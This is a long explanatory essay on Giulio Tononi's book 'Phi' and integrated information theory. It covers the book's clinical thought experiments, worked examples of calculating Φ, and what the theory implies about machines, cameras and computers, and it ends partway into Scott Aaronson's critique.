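# Giulio Tononi's "Phi: A Voyage from the Brain to the Soul" (2012)

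## What kind of book is "Phi", and what evidence does it start from?

*Phi: A Voyage from the Brain to the Soul* (2012) is an illustrated work of fiction in which the neuroscientist and psychiatrist Giulio Tononi sets out his theory of consciousness. Its protagonist, an elderly Galileo, dreams that he travels to find out what consciousness is and how the brain produces it, meeting scientists, painters and philosophers from several centuries. He arrives at integrated information theory (IIT), according to which consciousness is identical to the information a system generates as a single whole. Tononi uses the Greek letter Φ (phi) for the amount of this information, which gives the book its title. Pantheon published the book in New York in August 2012, and the Italian publisher Codice released an edition in 2014.

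Tononi is a professor of psychiatry at the University of Wisconsin, where he holds one chair in sleep medicine and another in consciousness science. He and the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman had earlier written *A Universe of Consciousness* and developed the Dynamic Core Hypothesis. Tam Hunt, who interviewed Tononi and reviewed the book in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Hi Phi*, dates Tononi's first publication on IIT to 1998. By 2012 several mathematical versions of Φ were in print. In his review *Phi*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch (2012) described the theory at that date as resting on two axioms taken from everyday experience: a conscious system has many states that it can tell apart, and it forms a single entity beyond its parts. Nobody could calculate Φ for a brain, and Hunt says it can be measured only in principle for all but the simplest systems.

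A few terms recur throughout. Information, in the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense, is the uncertainty removed when a system turns out to be in one of its possible states. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely states. A system's repertoire is the set of states it can take or distinguish. A photodiode, a light sensor that can only tell light from dark, has a repertoire of two. Integrated information, written Φ, is the information a system generates as a whole above what its parts generate separately. A complex is a set of elements among which Φ reaches a maximum, and Tononi claims that each complex has one consciousness. A quale (plural qualia) is the felt quality of an experience, such as the redness of red.

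### Galileo's dream and its notes

In *The Assayer*, Galileo argued that shape, quantity and motion would remain in the world if ears, tongues and noses disappeared, while smells, tastes and sounds would not. Physics went on to study shape, quantity and motion, and left the observer out. Tononi casts Galileo for this reason, writing in the preface that Galileo, having "removed the observer from nature", now has the job of putting the observer back. He adds, more practically, that Galileo was a master of thought experiments, and the book uses a great many.

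The prologue opens "Midway upon the journey of his dream", which alters the first line of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. Galileo floats above his own sleeping body, enters it through the nostrils with a breath and looks down on his brain as if it were a landscape. He cannot understand how matter could give rise to mind. Sanctorius, a physician at Padua who spent years living on a weighing scale, tells him that he has weighed people just before and after death and that nothing left the body, so there is no soul to look for.

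Like Dante's poem, the book has three parts, each with its own guide. Galileo's guide through the evidence is Frick, who represents Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who later studied consciousness. Alturi guides him through the theory. He is the mathematician Alan Turing, whose name Galileo garbles because he is hard of hearing. A bearded old man, plainly Charles Darwin, guides him through the implications. The table of contents lists an introduction and nine chapters for each part, with a one-line lesson for each chapter. Eight of the nine lessons in Part I begin "In which is shown", while all nine in Part III begin "In which is said", an apparently deliberate change of verb.

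The book is full of paintings, photographs and brain scans, and Tononi warns in the preface that he altered some of the pictures and quotations. Each chapter ends with notes in the voice of a sceptical scholar who seems to have come across the text by accident. In the notes to the prologue, the scholar observes that Galileo's papers contain no report of "this confused dream" and that the author probably made it up. Diem-Lane, in *Galileo's Telescope on Consciousness*, quotes another note in which the scholar finds the three guides a "bit too English". At the end of the chapter that introduces Φ, which Scientific American printed as *What Is the Fundamental Nature of Consciousness?* (2012), the scholar calls the result "far from satisfactory" and a doctored portrait by Arcimboldo "modified in bad taste, if not bad faith". The critic for the Los Angeles Review of Books, in *Phi by Giulio Tononi*,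 read the scholar's voice as a blanket disclaimer that leaves Tononi free to fantasise. Tononi also gives his sources in the notes, so a reader who skips them misses most of the link to the science.

Tononi invented the patients' cases in Part I. As the neuroscientist David Eagleman points out in *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2012), he freely makes up clinical histories for historical people. Copernicus, the first of them, died two decades before Galileo was born. Each invented case represents findings that neurologists made in real people, so the argument can be no stronger than those findings.

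### Cerebrum and cerebellum

In the book, Copernicus is in a vegetative state. A stroke has destroyed his cortex and his thalamus, the relay station deep in the brain that connects to the cortex. His eyes still move, but he experiences nothing. Tononi concludes that the corticothalamic system, the cortex and thalamus with their connections, generates consciousness. The next case is the painter Nicolas Poussin, who has lost his cerebellum, the smaller structure at the back of the head that helps control movement. Poussin's hand trembles, but Tononi writes that his mind is "rich and full".

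Losing the cerebrum abolishes consciousness and losing the cerebellum does not, although the cerebellum has more neurons. Frick explains this by comparing the two to great cities. The cerebrum is a noisy metropolis in which specialists argue, vote and keep one another informed. In a passage quoted by the Italian journal Testo e Senso, it is a democracy with neither a prince nor a pope, so disease can disable a district without ending consciousness. The cerebellum is a silent prison. Eagleman retells the fable behind it, in which a king so feared plots among his subjects that he had each of them shut in a cubicle, and the kingdom lost its soul because no one could communicate. Each part of the cerebellum processes its signals quickly and precisely, then sends out the result without exchanging information with its neighbours. On this account, consciousness depends on how neurons connect and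 very little on how many there are.

The comparison is right that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex. The 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, of which 16 billion, or 19%, are in the cortex. According to *A journey through the anatomy of the cerebellum*, the cerebellum contains up to 80% of the brain's neurons in 10% of the brain's weight. *Small but Mighty*, a review of myths about the cerebellum, gives a more cautious figure of over 50 billion, more than twice the number in the cortex. These totals are uncertain, and Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion for the whole brain. The cerebellum still ranks first, because the highest average for the cortex among the three studies that the 2024 review compares is 21 billion,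 well under half of the cautious figure for the cerebellum.

There is much less evidence about people who have no cerebellum. The condition, cerebellar agenesis, is rare, usually leaves some remnants of tissue, and has a high mortality. The case study *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* describes the behavioural data from living patients as few and inconsistent. Poor coordination and impaired movement are common, and outcomes range from early death to varying degrees of motor trouble. Loss of consciousness is not among the listed effects, which fits Tononi's view, but the data are sparse and mostly about movement, so we can learn little from them about what these patients experience.

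Patients with damage confined to the cerebellum are better documented. The 2026 review *The cognitive cerebellum* reports that clinicians have found changes in thinking and emotion that damage to the cortex cannot fully explain. The cerebellum also has two-way connections with the prefrontal cortex and becomes active in purely cognitive tasks. Poussin's mind might therefore have been more affected than his scene suggests. Tononi could reply that, in his account, a circuit outside the complex can influence experience by sending signals into it, as the eyes do. That would save the claim, but if every change in experience after cerebellar damage counts as a lost input, such damage can hardly ever count against the theory.

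### What consciousness can do without

The next three chapters are about the loss of the senses, movement and memory. Two blind painters of the Italian Renaissance, Gian Paolo Lomazzo and Sofonisba Anguissola, appear together. Lomazzo has lost his sight to eye disease but can still picture his canvas. Anguissola has damage to the visual cortex and can neither see nor visualise. Lomazzo's case shows that conscious vision does not require the sensory pathways, because he can still picture things without them.

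Galileo's friend M. is locked in, fully conscious but unable to speak or act. The nerves that would carry out his intentions lead away from the complex and, on Tononi's account, contribute nothing to what he experiences. In the chapter's lesson, Tononi adds that motor pathways are not sufficient for consciousness either. Copernicus, whose eyes move, would be an example.

The chapter "Empress Without Memory" extends the point to the many circuits that help people see, hear, remember, speak and act. Its central patient is evidently the woman whom Eagleman identifies as Veronica, a former love of Galileo's. Her hippocampus, a small structure that memory depends on, is damaged. She is conscious as she laments that someone has stolen the gift of memory from her "jewel box". The later chapter on Φ recalls a poetess and a viola da gamba player to illustrate loops of neurons that run out of the complex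 and back into it. These loops find the right word or decode a heard sentence, and only their results reach awareness.

All these cases rely on the inference that if a person is still conscious after losing a part, the part was not needed. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because a person can lose a part that contributed to experience and remain conscious with less of it. Anguissola remains conscious without her visual cortex, yet Tononi counts the cortex among the tissue that generates experience. Comparing the painters is a better test because it shows whether a whole kind of experience disappears along with the tissue. Visual imagery survives the loss of the eyes but not the loss of the visual cortex. Veronica's case is less clear, since she has presumably also lost the experience of recollecting her past.

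### Ishmael's two halves

Surgeons occasionally treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two cerebral hemispheres. In the book, Salerno does something similar to Ishmael in the crypt of Prince Venosa by freezing the connections between his hemispheres. Ishmael becomes two people, Ishma, who sees a lady, and El, who sees a brute. Neither sees that the lady and the brute are committing adultery until the connections warm up and Ishmael returns. Galileo later imagines the Italian word SONO ("I am") spread across both halves. Ishma would read SO ("I know") and El would read NO, leaving no one to say "I am".

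This case is an important test of IIT, because two hemispheres that cannot affect each other cannot form a single complex. In *Split-Brain*, a joint review by researchers on both sides of the question, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) warned that IIT may face a critical challenge if split-brain patients have one undivided consciousness.

The classic experiments closely resemble the scene with SONO. An experimenter shows the word "hot" on the left, where only the right hemisphere receives it, and "dog" on the right, where only the left hemisphere does. The patient, whose speech depends on the left hemisphere, reports "dog". The patient then draws a fire with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, but never combines the two words into the idea of a hot dog.

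Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, disputed the usual conclusion. Their two patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right, as the textbooks say. But wherever something appeared in the visual field, they could report its presence and location and identify it well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This held even on trials where they were highly confident, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two perceivers. Other researchers suggested that signals may cross through deeper structures that the surgeon spares, that each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side, or that one hemisphere may cue the other through a tiny movement of the eyes or face (cross-cueing). In 2020 de Haan and colleagues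 agreed that the evidence was not enough to establish whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

Evidence from new patients has since strengthened the classical side. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four people who had had surgery in Germany, three of them with the corpus callosum completely cut. In one task, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to identify the matching spot.

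| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct, same hand | Correct, opposite hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ also insisted that she felt nothing when an object lay in her left hand, though she could accurately locate touches on that hand. TJ's touch results are hard to dismiss, but most of the other tests had only a few trials, and the pattern has exceptions. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as chance performance because the p-value was 0.058. He also copied block patterns equally well with either hand.

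The two camps met in March 2026 at a Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Michael Miller, who leads the work on the German patients, reported that he found no sign of unified control when some of them did a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes. Edward de Haan, one of Pinto's co-authors, stood by the earlier results but softened the wording slightly. The 2017 paper had said that surgery does not create two conscious perceivers, and he now wrote that it does not "necessarily" create two conscious agents.

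BT is the most interesting of the four for the theory. Bekir and colleagues expected him to fail everything except the visual tests, because the fibres he had kept normally connect visual areas, but six years after surgery he passed every test. Koch argued at the symposium that IIT implies this result. On his account, Φ for the whole cortex falls as the surgeon cuts, and one mind becomes two when it drops below the value for one of the hemispheres. The centimetre of fibres BT kept prevented that. But nobody has calculated where that point lies, so if BT had failed the tests, Koch could just as easily have said that a centimetre was too little. All of these results also show only whether information crosses between the hemispheres. Inferring the number of minds from that requires a further premise, which is more or less the theory that Ishmael's case is supposed to support.

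In the following chapter, Tononi proposes that consciousness can divide even in a brain that has not been cut, if some regions do not communicate with others. His example is Teresa, who can see but does not know it. This is the only lesson in Part I that he marks as "said" rather than "shown".

### Seizure and dreamless sleep

In the last two cases, the brain is intact. During certain seizures, cortical neurons fire strongly and in step, and consciousness fades even though the cells are more active than usual, so activity alone cannot make a brain conscious. Sleep is Tononi's own field, and in dreamless sleep the neurons can only be on or off together. In both conditions, the neurons all do the same thing at once, which leaves the brain with few different states.

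Frick and Galileo try this out on a sleeping Frenchman. In Diem-Lane's account, Galileo shakes him awake and asks what was on his mind, and he snaps that nothing was. He falls asleep again, his eyes begin to dart about, and when they wake him a second time he reports vivid images. Frick explains the difference by comparing sleep to the sea. In deep sleep, slow, heavy waves roll across all of it in unison, while in a dream the surface is shallow and choppy and no two patches move alike.

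The Frenchman, whom Testo e Senso takes to be Descartes, disagrees. He says that consciousness never lapses and does not need the brain to exist. The second claim is metaphysical, and no awakening could test it, but the first is a problem for Tononi. A sleeper who reports nothing may have experienced nothing or may have forgotten it, and Veronica has already shown Galileo that a person can be conscious and keep no memory of it. The contrast between the two awakenings cannot settle the matter, because dreams may be easier to remember. Tononi has to base his case on the brain waves and explain why a brain should have no experience at all when the activity of its neurons rises and falls together.

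## How does the book argue that consciousness is integrated information?

By the end of Part I, Galileo knows which parts of the brain seem necessary for consciousness. In Part II, he looks for the property that sets those parts apart. Alturi compares the brain to a very fine machine, which can tell red from blue if it carries out the right calculations. But as the reviewer in Testo e Senso explains, Galileo could fully understand how neurons distinguish colours and still not know why he vividly sees a red apple. Tononi approaches this puzzle through the simplest distinction, between light and dark.

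### From the photodiode to the camera

Galileo sits facing a white screen that fills his field of view and reports whether it is light or dark. Alturi remarks that a photodiode could do the same. Current flows through it when the screen lights up and stops when the screen goes dark. Both distinguish light from dark, but presumably only Galileo sees anything.

*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) works through the same thought experiment in more detail. When the screen goes dark, the photodiode enters one of its two states, which yields one bit of information. A person who sees the darkness enters one of an immense number of states. If the screen showed random frames from every film ever made, each frame would put the person in a different state, and seeing pure darkness rules out all those other states. The person doesn't have to think of any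 of these alternatives. Darkness yields as much information as a busy street because the amount of information depends only on the number of alternatives.

This explanation of why Galileo is conscious works only if ruling out alternatives has something to do with experience. Tononi asserts that connection without argument, as Cerullo (2015) complains in *The Problem with Phi*. Galileo differs from a photodiode in many other ways, and any of them might be what makes him conscious.

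Tononi uses the digital camera to show that a large repertoire is not enough for consciousness. A sensor with a million photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, or a million bits, and it too would enter a different state for every film frame. By repertoire alone, the camera could be as conscious as Galileo or more so. Hardly anyone believes that, so Tononi looks for a second requirement. But his appeal to common sense is selective. In the chapter "The Many and the One", a character called J. agrees that a camera sensor experiences nothing but grants a single photodiode "a wisp of consciousness". Most people who dismiss the camera would dismiss the photodiode too. Tononi therefore has to explain why a million photodiodes together would have less experience than one.

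### Twelve men and one sentence

J. is the psychologist and philosopher William James, and Tononi builds his lines partly from James's *Principles of Psychology*. J. gives each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Galileo applies this to the sensor, where each photodiode has only one dot of the picture. He then imagines one astronomer watching the sky in Padua while another watches it from the opposite side of the earth. No single consciousness sees the whole sky, because the two astronomers cannot interact. Distance is not the reason, since two photodiodes a fraction of an inch apart cannot interact either.

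Alturi asks how anyone could demonstrate the difference. Galileo suggests cutting the sensor in two with Occam's razor, leaving half a million photodiodes on each side. The camera still takes a perfect picture of the word SONO, because each photodiode still registers its own dot. But when Ishmael's hemispheres were cut off from each other, nobody was left to read the word. Someone whose connections are intact cannot divide the experience at will, for example by seeing SO without NO or a shape without its colour.

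Galileo then calculates how much information the camera generates. Each photodiode generates one bit, and the whole sensor generates a million. Subtracting the million bits that the photodiodes generate separately leaves nothing, so there is no need to count the sensor as an entity in addition to its photodiodes. J. proposes calling what is left after such a subtraction "integrated information".

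Tononi does not do the same subtraction for Ishmael. He infers from what the two halves experience that Ishmael has something left over, and researchers still disagree about how many minds a real split brain contains. The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because a bystander who collected the reports of Ishma and El could put SO and NO back together, just as the camera's display does. So the cut matters only to a viewer inside the system, and Tononi assumes from the start that Ishmael has one and the camera does not.

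### Alturi's objections

Alturi says that choosing between the camera and its photodiodes is a matter of perspective. Galileo answers that how an observer prefers to describe Ishmael makes no difference, because either somebody reads "I am" or nobody does. Alturi then asks why being indivisible without loss should matter for consciousness, since plenty of other things are too. He also objects that the loss depends on where one makes the cut.

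J. takes up only the problem of where to cut. Galileo's solution is the minimum cut, the one that leaves the whole with the least information beyond that of its parts. In an example from Balduzzi and Tononi, four units form two separate pairs, and the members of each pair copy each other. A cut between the pairs loses nothing, so integrated information is 0 bits. A cut that splits both pairs loses 4 bits. Without a rule for choosing the cut, the same four units could count as completely integrated or not integrated at all.

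The mathematics needs a correction that the book omits. Separating one unit from a large system usually loses less information than cutting the system in half, because one unit has few states. To compare cuts fairly, Balduzzi and Tononi divide the loss by a number that depends on the sizes of the parts. For a cut in two, this number is the size of the smaller part's repertoire in bits. The choice is reasonable, but Galileo's argument doesn't require it.

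Once they have settled on the symbol Φ, Alturi draws an absurd conclusion from it. Any interacting elements have some integrated information, so if that is consciousness, Alturi's brain without one neuron is another, slightly diminished Alturi, and there are millions of these. His body is also conscious, with its weakest link perhaps at the neck, and so are the three men in conversation, a city and the whole world. There would be selves inside selves, like the layers of an onion. Galileo replies that only the core, where Φ is highest, is conscious. Two people talking do not merge into a third mind, just as two raindrops either bounce apart or fuse and never overlap. J. calls the core a complex.

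This reply gets rid of the extra selves without giving much reason to think they do not exist. Occam's razor is a reason not to add entities without need, but Alturi deduced these selves from Galileo's definition rather than adding them. Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 rule was also looser than the raindrops suggest, and they said explicitly that complexes could overlap. A set of elements with some Φ counted as a complex unless a larger set containing it had a higher Φ. That rules out the Alturi with one neuron missing, but it leaves his body as a second, dimmer consciousness around the first.

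Nobody in the chapter explains why irreducibility should matter for consciousness. J. continues with "If integrated information has something to do with consciousness", and Alturi deduces the onion from the same assumption. When J. asks at the end whether this might explain consciousness, Galileo says only that "it may be", but he then concludes in writing, without hedging, that every complex contains one consciousness.

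Tononi and his colleagues do give an answer in their technical papers. They start from the theory's two axioms about experience and infer that whatever generates experience must also have many states and be a single whole. This makes integrated information a plausible requirement for consciousness, but many other things might be required too. To rule these out, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list the essential properties of experience, match each to a physical property, and argue that nothing else is needed because experience has no other essential properties. They call the step from experience to physics an inference to a good explanation, so a critic can reject it without contradiction.

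### Φ for two units

The scholar in the book's notes suspects that the author was avoiding equations "at all costs" and refers readers to several papers for the mathematics. One of the formulas, a measure that Balduzzi and Tononi defined in 2008, applies to small networks of units that are either on or off and change in steps.

The calculation looks backwards in time. At first, every previous state of the network counts as equally likely. The present state then rules out the previous states that could not have led to it, and the information generated is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

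information = H(all previous states) − H(previous states, given the present one)

H is Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The same calculation is then made for each part alone, with signals from the other parts treated as random noise. Φ measures how much further the whole narrows down the past than the parts do together. For a cut into parts A and B:

Φ = Σ p(whole) × log₂ [ p(whole) / ( p(A) × p(B) ) ]

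Here p(whole) is the probability of each previous state according to the whole network, p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities according to the separate parts, and the sum runs over all previous states.

Suppose that units A and B each copy what the other did one step earlier, and that A is now on and B off. The two units had four possible previous states, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Only one of those states, A off and B on, could have led to the present one, so the whole generates 2 bits of information. When A is considered alone, the signal from B that turned it on counts as noise, so A's state gives no information about A's own past. The same holds for B. The parts taken separately therefore leave all four previous states equally likely, and Φ = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits.

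If each unit instead copies itself, the present state again has only one possible predecessor, and the whole still generates 2 bits. But each unit's state now identifies that unit's own previous state, which accounts for one bit per unit. The parts already identify the previous state of the whole, so Φ = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0. This second pair resembles the camera sensor. It has the same repertoire of four states as the first pair and differs only in its wiring.

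The measure also differs from the book's argument, which is about how many states a system can take. Two units that switch on and off at random can take all four states, but they generate no information because any past could have led to the present. Φ can also change from one moment to the next in the same network. In a ring of three units, each of which turns on only if the other two were on, a state with one unit on has a single possible cause and yields 3 bits. The state with all three off has four possible causes and yields 1 bit.

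Balduzzi and Tononi also looked for wirings that produce a high Φ. If every unit does the same thing and connects to every other unit in the same way, expected Φ never exceeds 1 bit, however large the network. Tononi told the *New York Times* that such a network is either all on or all off (Zimmer 2010). Networks of tightly knit modules with weak links between them also have a low Φ, but for the opposite reason. In one example, each module had 1.2 bits and the whole network had only 0.7. A network of eight units with varied connections and several feedback loops reached 3.75 bits.

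These results fit the brain cases in Part I. The cerebellum resembles the modules, the brain in a seizure or dreamless sleep resembles the uniform network, and the waking cortex resembles the varied one. But Balduzzi and Tononi describe their networks, most with a dozen units or fewer, as too small to be realistic, and they could not optimise Φ for larger ones because the computation was too demanding. The resemblance makes Tononi's explanation of the brain cases coherent, but the results are not measurements of any brain.

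### Darkness as a shape

The second claim of Part II is that the quality of an experience is a shape, since a single number cannot explain why seeing darkness differs from hearing a note. Tononi develops this claim in chapters on darkness and in "The Palace of Light". According to Testo e Senso, perceiving darkness requires the large repertoire of the whole complex, as perceiving pain does. A photodiode distinguishes dark only from light, whereas Galileo's experience of darkness also differs from seeing red, seeing a face or hearing a sound.

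Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, argued that a photodiode with some minimal consciousness would not experience light. A temperature sensor with the same internal wiring would have exactly the same experience, which they put into words as "it is like this rather than not like this". To experience light as people do, a system would need many more mechanisms to distinguish light from everything else.

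The geometry comes from Balduzzi and Tononi's *Qualia* (2009), which describes a space with one axis for each possible state of the complex. Each mechanism, alone or combined with others, narrows down the possible states and so marks a point in this space. Arrows between the points show what each mechanism adds, and together they form the shape, or quale.

The two units that copy each other, for example, have four states, so the space has four axes. With no mechanism at work, all four previous states are equally likely, which gives the point (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The connection from B to A narrows these to two states, the connection from A to B narrows them to a different two, and both together leave one. These four cases give the four points of a diamond whose height, from complete ignorance to certainty, is the Φ of 2 bits. The height of the shape is therefore the quantity of an experience, and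 the rest of the shape is its quality.

Koch considers this one of the theory's strengths, because it can capture why blue is more like red than like pain. The shapes of two colours should be more alike than the shapes of a colour and a pain. Comparing them would test the theory, but nobody can draw them, because the number of axes doubles with every unit. A complex of only 300 on-off units would need about 10^90 axes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even if the shapes did match the similarities between experiences, Alturi could still ask why such a shape should feel like anything.

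### The measure since 2012

Tononi's verbal definition of integrated information has stayed the same in every version of the theory, but many formulas fit it. *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight nodes and found no two that agreed consistently. The choice of formula therefore affects which systems the theory counts as conscious, and to what degree.

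In the 2014 version, Oizumi and colleagues used SONO again to illustrate that experience is unified, but they changed the mathematics considerably. A mechanism now has to constrain both the past and the future of its system. Φ, previously a number of bits, now measures how much the cut changes the whole structure of causes and effects, calculated from how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. Complexes can no longer overlap, so the formal theory now includes the rule that Galileo illustrated with raindrops.

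They also required every part of a complex to affect the rest and be affected by it. Their analogy is an employee who transcribes recordings of board meetings. The board affects what he writes, but he cannot affect the board, so he is not part of it. For the same reason, a network in which signals travel only forwards now has a Φ of zero, and Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, list such networks, along with heaps of sand, among things that are not conscious. In 2008, forward-only networks could still score above zero, and some designs scored higher as they grew.

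This reverses the result for the simple photodiode. J. gives it one bit because it has two states. Under the 2008 rules, a single unit that responds only to outside light would generate no integrated information, because outside signals count as noise, but a sensor that passes its state to a second unit would have 1 bit. Under the 2014 rules, that one-way device has no experience. Oizumi and colleagues describe a different photodiode in which the second unit also feeds back and makes the sensor more sensitive to light. This version has a Φ of 1 and is minimally conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* also presents the photodiode as the simplest conscious system, assuming that its two elements signal to each other.

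In 2023, Albantakis and colleagues replaced the measure again. They multiply how far a system raises the probability of a state above chance by how strongly it concentrates on that state:

intrinsic information = p × log₂(p ÷ chance)

If a pair of units makes one of its four states certain, it scores 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2. If it makes that state only 50% likely, it scores ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½. A larger system can therefore score lower than a smaller one if it spreads its influence over too many states.

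They also split Φ into two quantities. The system's own integrated information, φ, determines which units form a complex. In one example, a pair of units has a φ of 0.17, a trio containing the pair has 0.13 and one unit of the pair has 0.04, so the pair is the complex. Capital Φ now stands for the amount of consciousness and is a sum over all the causal distinctions within the complex and the relations between them.

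The one-way photodiode still scores zero in this version, because a system must have both a cause and an effect within itself. But single units, which the 2014 rules excluded because they can't be divided, can now have a φ above zero. So a photodiode could still have J.'s wisp of consciousness if its present state depends on its own past as well as on the light.

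## What does the book imply about machines, animals and pain?

If the brain is just a very fine calculating machine, as Alturi suggests, another machine could do what it does. The historical Turing similarly proposed judging a machine by whether someone conversing with it could tell it from a person (the Turing test). The book's camera example counts against judging machines by what they do, because the camera ranks below a single photodiode in consciousness even though its sensor records a scene in more detail than anyone could describe.

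So consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on how well the system performs or what it is made of. J. wonders what would happen if someone cut a brain's white matter until the brain lay in a million separate grains, like corn on a cob. Alturi dismisses the question, but Galileo's definition implies that the brain would then contain at most a million tiny consciousnesses, even though all its nerve tissue would still be there.

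Galileo's argument against the camera does not settle whether a programmed computer could be conscious, because a computer's parts, unlike the camera's, interact. He and Alturi do not discuss computers in the chapter on Φ.

The book has a mechanical character, the Mannequin. The Los Angeles Review of Books critic calls it a Turing machine, the abstract rule-following device Turing used to define computation, and says it oppresses the seekers after truth without emotion. Koch sees it as a stand-in for Mephistopheles, the devil of the Faust legend. In the last chapter it poses logical paradoxes, then leaves the dying Galileo reunited with his daughter. A figure that reasons without feeling suits a theory that separates intelligence from experience. But coldness alone does not show that the Mannequin is unconscious, because Tononi had already written that a conscious machine might have no emotions.

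### From a better Turing test to the circuits

In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Koch and Tononi (2008) predicted that people would eventually build a conscious machine, since consciousness depends only on natural laws. They argued from patients, as Part I of the book does, that consciousness doesn't require senses, movement, memory or language, and they added emotion, attention and self-reflection to the list. To extend this to machines, they assumed that if an evolved organism can be conscious without something, a machine can too.

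Koch and Tononi also proposed a test. A conscious machine shown a frame from the film *Repo Man* should recognise a liquor-store robbery and explain that one man has his hands up because the other is pointing a gun at him. It would have to do this for any scene, well enough that a judge could not tell it from a person. They reasoned that telling one scene from countless others requires a large repertoire within a single system. In 2008 no program came close. AI models now routinely describe such pictures, so it matters whether success is a sign of integration.

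By 2014, Tononi and Koch had concluded that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness. Over a limited number of steps, a network with feedback can be matched almost exactly by a larger one in which signals travel only forwards. Forward-only networks have a Φ of zero under the 2014 rules, so a machine could behave just like a person and experience nothing. Tononi and Koch still thought behaviour was a good first guide to consciousness in people and other evolved organisms.

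Tononi and Koch then considered a computer that simulates every relevant neuron and synapse of a human brain. Functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, would expect the simulation to be conscious. Tononi and Koch argued that it would not be, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. The analogy illustrates their view more than it supports it. A simulated star has no mass, but a simulated calculation is still a calculation, so the analogy works only if consciousness is more like mass than like calculation, which is the point in dispute.

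The computer running the simulation is as real as a brain, so Tononi and Koch would assess its transistors. Φ depends on how physical units constrain one another's past and future states. Loading a different program changes the settings in the computer's memory but not its wiring, so each transistor still exchanges signals with only a few others. Tononi and Koch therefore suspected that a computer would divide into many tiny complexes of low Φ, whatever it was simulating.

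The essay *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) draws the same conclusion for any software but allows that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) imagines a version of the theory in which Φ measures the integration of the abstract program, regardless of the hardware running it. According to the 2021 essay, the theory cannot be applied to a program this way because a virtual structure does not exist by itself and so has no causal power.

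### Four units and their simulation

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), including Tononi and Koch, tested the suspicion on a very small computer in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The computer simulated a system of four on-off units, which formed a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer itself had 117 units. Some stored the current state of the simulation, others stored a table of which state follows which, and a selector looked up the next state while a clock kept time. The computer needed eight updates for each step of the original system, but it went through exactly the same sequence of states.

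The computer as a whole had no integrated information. It broke down into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. The researchers then had it simulate a different four-unit system. The new system's causal structure differed substantially from the first's, but the computer's stayed much the same. Grouping the computer's units into larger ones did not reproduce the original structure either.

A functionalist can accept that these calculations show what IIT implies about computers and still reject Φ as a measure of consciousness. Marshall and colleagues also extend the result from 117 units to a real processor by argument, not calculation. They reason that a larger computer of the same design could simulate anything, but that its signals would still pass through bottlenecks that keep it from forming a large complex. Under IIT, even that computer would contain many separate specks of experience,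 as the camera does.

Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional computers. They leave open whether quantum computers or neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, could be conscious, and they propose to model a neuromorphic computer first. Neuromorphic chips lack the bottlenecks that made the 117-unit computer manageable to analyze, so Φ is hardest to assess in the machines where it is most likely to be high.

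They mention generative AI as a reason the question is pressing, but don't assess language models separately. Their general conclusion still covers language models on conventional chips, because it applies whatever software the chips run. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, also argues that language models are not conscious, but his argument doesn't support IIT. He starts from the requirement that a theory of consciousness be falsifiable and non-trivial, and argues that many theories based on causal structure also fail that requirement.

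### Aaronson's grid

Findlay and colleagues found a system that does the same thing as another but has far less Φ. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, published in May 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had pointed out the opposite problem, that some systems do almost nothing yet have an enormous Φ. He asked IIT only to classify the clear cases correctly, with people as conscious and DVD players as not, and not to explain why consciousness exists at all.

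Aaronson used a simplified measure. For a cut into parts A and B, he scrambled the inputs to one part, held the other part's inputs fixed, and measured how uncertain the other part's outputs became:

Φ(A, B) = H(outputs of B, with A's inputs random) + H(outputs of A, with B's inputs random)

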